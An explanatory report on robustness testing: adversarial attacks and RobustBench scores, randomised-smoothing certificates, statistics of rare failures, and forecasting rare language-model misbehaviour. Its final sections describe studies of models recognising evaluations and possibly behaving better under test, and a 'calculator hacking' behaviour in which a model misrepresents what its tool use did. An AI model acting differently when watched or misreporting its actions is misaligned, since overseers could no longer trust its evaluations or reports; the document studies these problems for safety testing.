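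2. Run the network forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value.
3. Raise each value that has a positive gradient by a small step α, and lower each value that has a negative gradient by the same amount.
4. Move any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then check whether the network still gives the right class.

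With Π for the correction in step 4, each repetition is

```
x ← Π[ x + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x), y) ) ]
```

A search with K steps takes K forward and K backward passes, plus a forward pass for the final check. A backward pass needs about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass, so a 40-step search needs about as much as 121 forward passes. Running it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images needs about as much as 1.2 million forward passes, while training on 50,000 images for 200 epochs would need as much as 30 million. The whole test therefore takes about 4% of the arithmetic of a training run, or 40% if the tester repeats each search from ten random starting points.

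### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

A search that finds an adversarial example shows that the network fails on that image, but when a search finds none, the image may be safe or the search may have been too weak. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a tester can then claim only that one specific attack failed to find an example. Robust accuracy measured by such searches is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

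The search for harmful changes may be weak because it takes too few steps, or because the network's gradient doesn't show which changes to try, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose an engineer rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image enters the network. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the search makes no progress. The network will look almost as accurate under attack as without one. But a change of 8 levels is enough to move any value to a neighbouring multiple, so harmful changes may still exist. An attacker can look for them by leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation, or by finding changes that fool a similar network without rounding and trying them on this one.

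In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into a standard suite, AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that use different losses and adjust their own step size. Another searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The last tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help the attack. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a single-author review, reports that when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

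Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the *RobustBench* leaderboard around this suite. They also invite adaptive attacks, each designed against a particular defence, so that researchers don't build new defences that withstand only AutoAttack. The table gives some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last column is the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured.

| Network | Ordinary images | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
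|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |
| Stable Neural ODE, 2021 | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Top entry, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |

Adversarial training runs the search during training and teaches the network the right answers for the examples the search finds. With a ten-step search, each update takes about 11 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The top entry also trained on 300 million synthetic images. It still gets about one image in four wrong under attack, compared with one in 16 without an attack.

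AutoAttack can itself overstate robustness. The Stable Neural ODE network would rank fifth on the leaderboard by its AutoAttack score, but a transferred attack lowered that score by seven points, and the network now ranks 16th. The MeanSparse network would rank first on AutoAttack alone. If nobody has tried an adaptive attack on a network, the leaderboard's two columns agree because the AutoAttack score is the only result available.

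These are still the leading published scores on the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 list, the newest from 2024. The top CIFAR-100 entry has 75.22% accuracy on ordinary images and, according to RobustBench, a best known robust accuracy of 42.66%. A perfect score may be impossible under the CIFAR-10 limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a scaling study in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too.

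Critics have also called the test too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors flag almost all of AutoAttack's images. This argument is fair when attackers don't know about the detector, but those who do can search for changes that fool it as well. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten detection methods.

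The more serious limitation is that the score covers only one kind of change. Shifting an image's hue and saturation while keeping its brightness can reduce a network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to below 10%, and such shifts can be far larger than 8/255. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing, even where the average over attacks had improved. Network intrusion detectors had a similar problem with attack families held out of training. A fixed set of attacks also overstates the robustness of language models, because real adversaries adapt to the model they are attacking.

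### Certificates from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within some limit can alter the model's answer, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, methods that prove this exactly from a network's weights had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by treating the network f as a black box. It replaces f with a smoothed classifier g, which runs f on many copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common class.

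Two images that differ only slightly produce noisy copies that overlap heavily, so f cannot give the two sets of copies very different answers overall. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that f gives the top class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer stays the same for every change shorter than

```
R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )
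```

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit. The length here is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two probits are 2.326 and −2.326, and the radius is 0.25 × 4.652 = 1.16.

The proof finds the classifier that would lose the top class fastest as the image changes, given what the tester knows about f. This turns out to be a linear one, and after a change of length d its probability of the top class is

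```
Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ )
```

In the example, this probability falls from 0.99 to 0.91 at a length of 0.5, to 0.63 at 1.0 and to 0.50 at 1.16, where the runner-up class becomes equally likely. No classifier can do worse, so the certificate is valid for all of them. No formula can give a larger radius without more information about f.

The tester can't compute p_A exactly, so has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. In the example, 0.99 has to be this lower bound, and 0.01 is the remainder. Certifying one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 took 110 seconds, so they certified only 500 of the 50,000 validation images. Certifying all of them would have taken about 64 days on one graphics card.

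Adding copies increases the certified radius very slowly. If all n copies receive the same class, the lower limit on p_A at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.23 for 1,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000.

Noise also lowers ordinary accuracy. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, with the best noise level for each radius. An image counts towards certified accuracy at a given radius if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly and its certificate reaches that radius.

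| Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels to one value, or of 8 levels to each of 1,000 values. A change of 8 levels to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, which RobustBench's limit allows, has a length of 1.74. The certificate of 1.16 covers only about 5 levels on every value, so it falls short of that limit. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, the same radius covers less than one level on every value.

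*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only a ball around the input, with the same radius in every direction, though researchers have developed other kinds of noise for other shapes. A rotated picture is usually far outside the ball. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original classifier f, so a company has to release g and run it on many noisy copies of the input for each prediction. A certificate can also hold for a wrong answer, because it shows only that the answer won't change.

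### What zero failures in n trials allow

Many rare failures need no attacker. They happen because a model in wide use receives so many inputs. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p for which this chance is below 5% are hard to believe after a clean test, so the 95% upper limit on p is

```
1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
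```

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996. Cohen and colleagues' limit for n matching copies is the same calculation at a stricter confidence level. After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 0.001, which would produce 10,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering the limit to one failure in ten million uses would take 30 million clean trials. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

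The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester writes 30 prompts and makes 100 trivial variations of each, and the model treats all variations of a prompt alike, the 3,000 trials count as only 30, and the upper limit is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. A grading program that misses half of them doubles the limit. The trials must also come from the same distribution as real use, and those in a hand-written test set almost never do.

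### Forecasting failures from the most dangerous queries

A language model can give different answers to the same query, so a test that records one answer per query can miss rare failures. A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a given behavior its elicitation probability, and they use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred in testing.

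The risk mostly comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records, describes how the largest values grow as a sample gets bigger. Jones and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. Draw m queries from the distribution expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
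2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each one, find the share S of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the most dangerous query by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The next two tenfold increases take it to 2.67 and 1.78. So the most dangerous of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 60, although a test with 1,000 queries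 and one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

Small risks on many queries can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The same forecasts give an estimate of this combined risk.

Jones and colleagues tested the extreme-value method by generating up to 100,000 queries per topic, making forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and comparing those forecasts with results from the rest. For requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value. Some were very far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk,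 which is the worse mistake for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

Most of those tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a single forward pass can compute it. In a smaller test closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and searched them for a telling keyword. The method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half 75% of the time. This version takes far more computation, since 1,000 queries with 100 answers each require generating and grading 100,000 answers.

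Extending the line is reasonable only if the test has already reached the extreme tail. If the dangerous kind of query makes up one in a million, a test of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and the ten highest scores will come from other kinds of query. With only ten points, one odd query can also tilt the line. The largest deployment Jones and colleagues simulated was less than a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular models answer billions of queries. They also kept the kind of query the same throughout, but users' habits change, and adversaries in particular will change the queries they send.

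### When a model can tell a test from real use

Limits such as 3/n and forecasts from the tail both assume that the model responds to a case the same way in testing as in use. A language model may detect that a conversation looks like a test and fail less often in it. If a model identifies 99% of test cases as tests and never fails on those, 3,000 trials without a failure contain only 30 informative ones, and the upper limit on its failure rate in use rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

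Models that write out their reasoning sometimes mention that they may be in a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two sets of rates come from different tests, so they don't show that one model was more aware than the other. They are also lower limits on how often the models recognised a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

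Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this prompted awareness and measures it separately from unprompted remarks. *EvalDetectBench* gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether someone was likely to score the output. The AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

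These figures depend on which conversations are used to represent real use. Every judge rated transcripts written by one Claude model as most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues treat the awareness a model reports when asked as an upper limit on what it would notice unasked, but this assumes that models answer honestly. Tests on internal activity don't need that assumption. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

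Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The first two findings can both be right, since a model can notice a test without acting on it, and the effect may depend on the model and the task. A tester who sees good behaviour in a recognisable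 test can't tell whether recognising the test influenced it.

### Tests built from real conversations

One alternative to writing test prompts is to reuse real user conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations with its current model, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release, which the developer can later check against real traffic.

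Simulated conversations are much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests are. When asked whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100% of the traditional ones as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Its reasoning referred to being tested in 26.8% of the runs designed to provoke scheming, but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Most traditional tests contained obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, that made them recognisable.

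The researchers compared the simulation with an older method, which uses prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. Across several GPT-5 releases, both methods could cover 13 cases in which the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 and the older method in 7. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Assuming that every rate would stay the same did about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates hardly moved, but the simulation did better on 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

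The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software around the model. These differences are harder to remove when a model edits files or sends network requests, because the tester has to imitate everything the model might interact with. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another model make up the tools' responses. A judge comparing a real and a simulated run picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% after the simulator was given the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses.

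Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

Making test conversations realistic does not remove the limits on sample size. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Testers could oversample the conversations most likely to cause trouble and correct for that afterwards, as they can when choosing images to label, but only if the records include the dangerous kind of conversation. The AI Security Institute points out in its case study that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use. Testers have to invent those situations, and a model with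 information about its normal use could infer from the difference that it is being tested.
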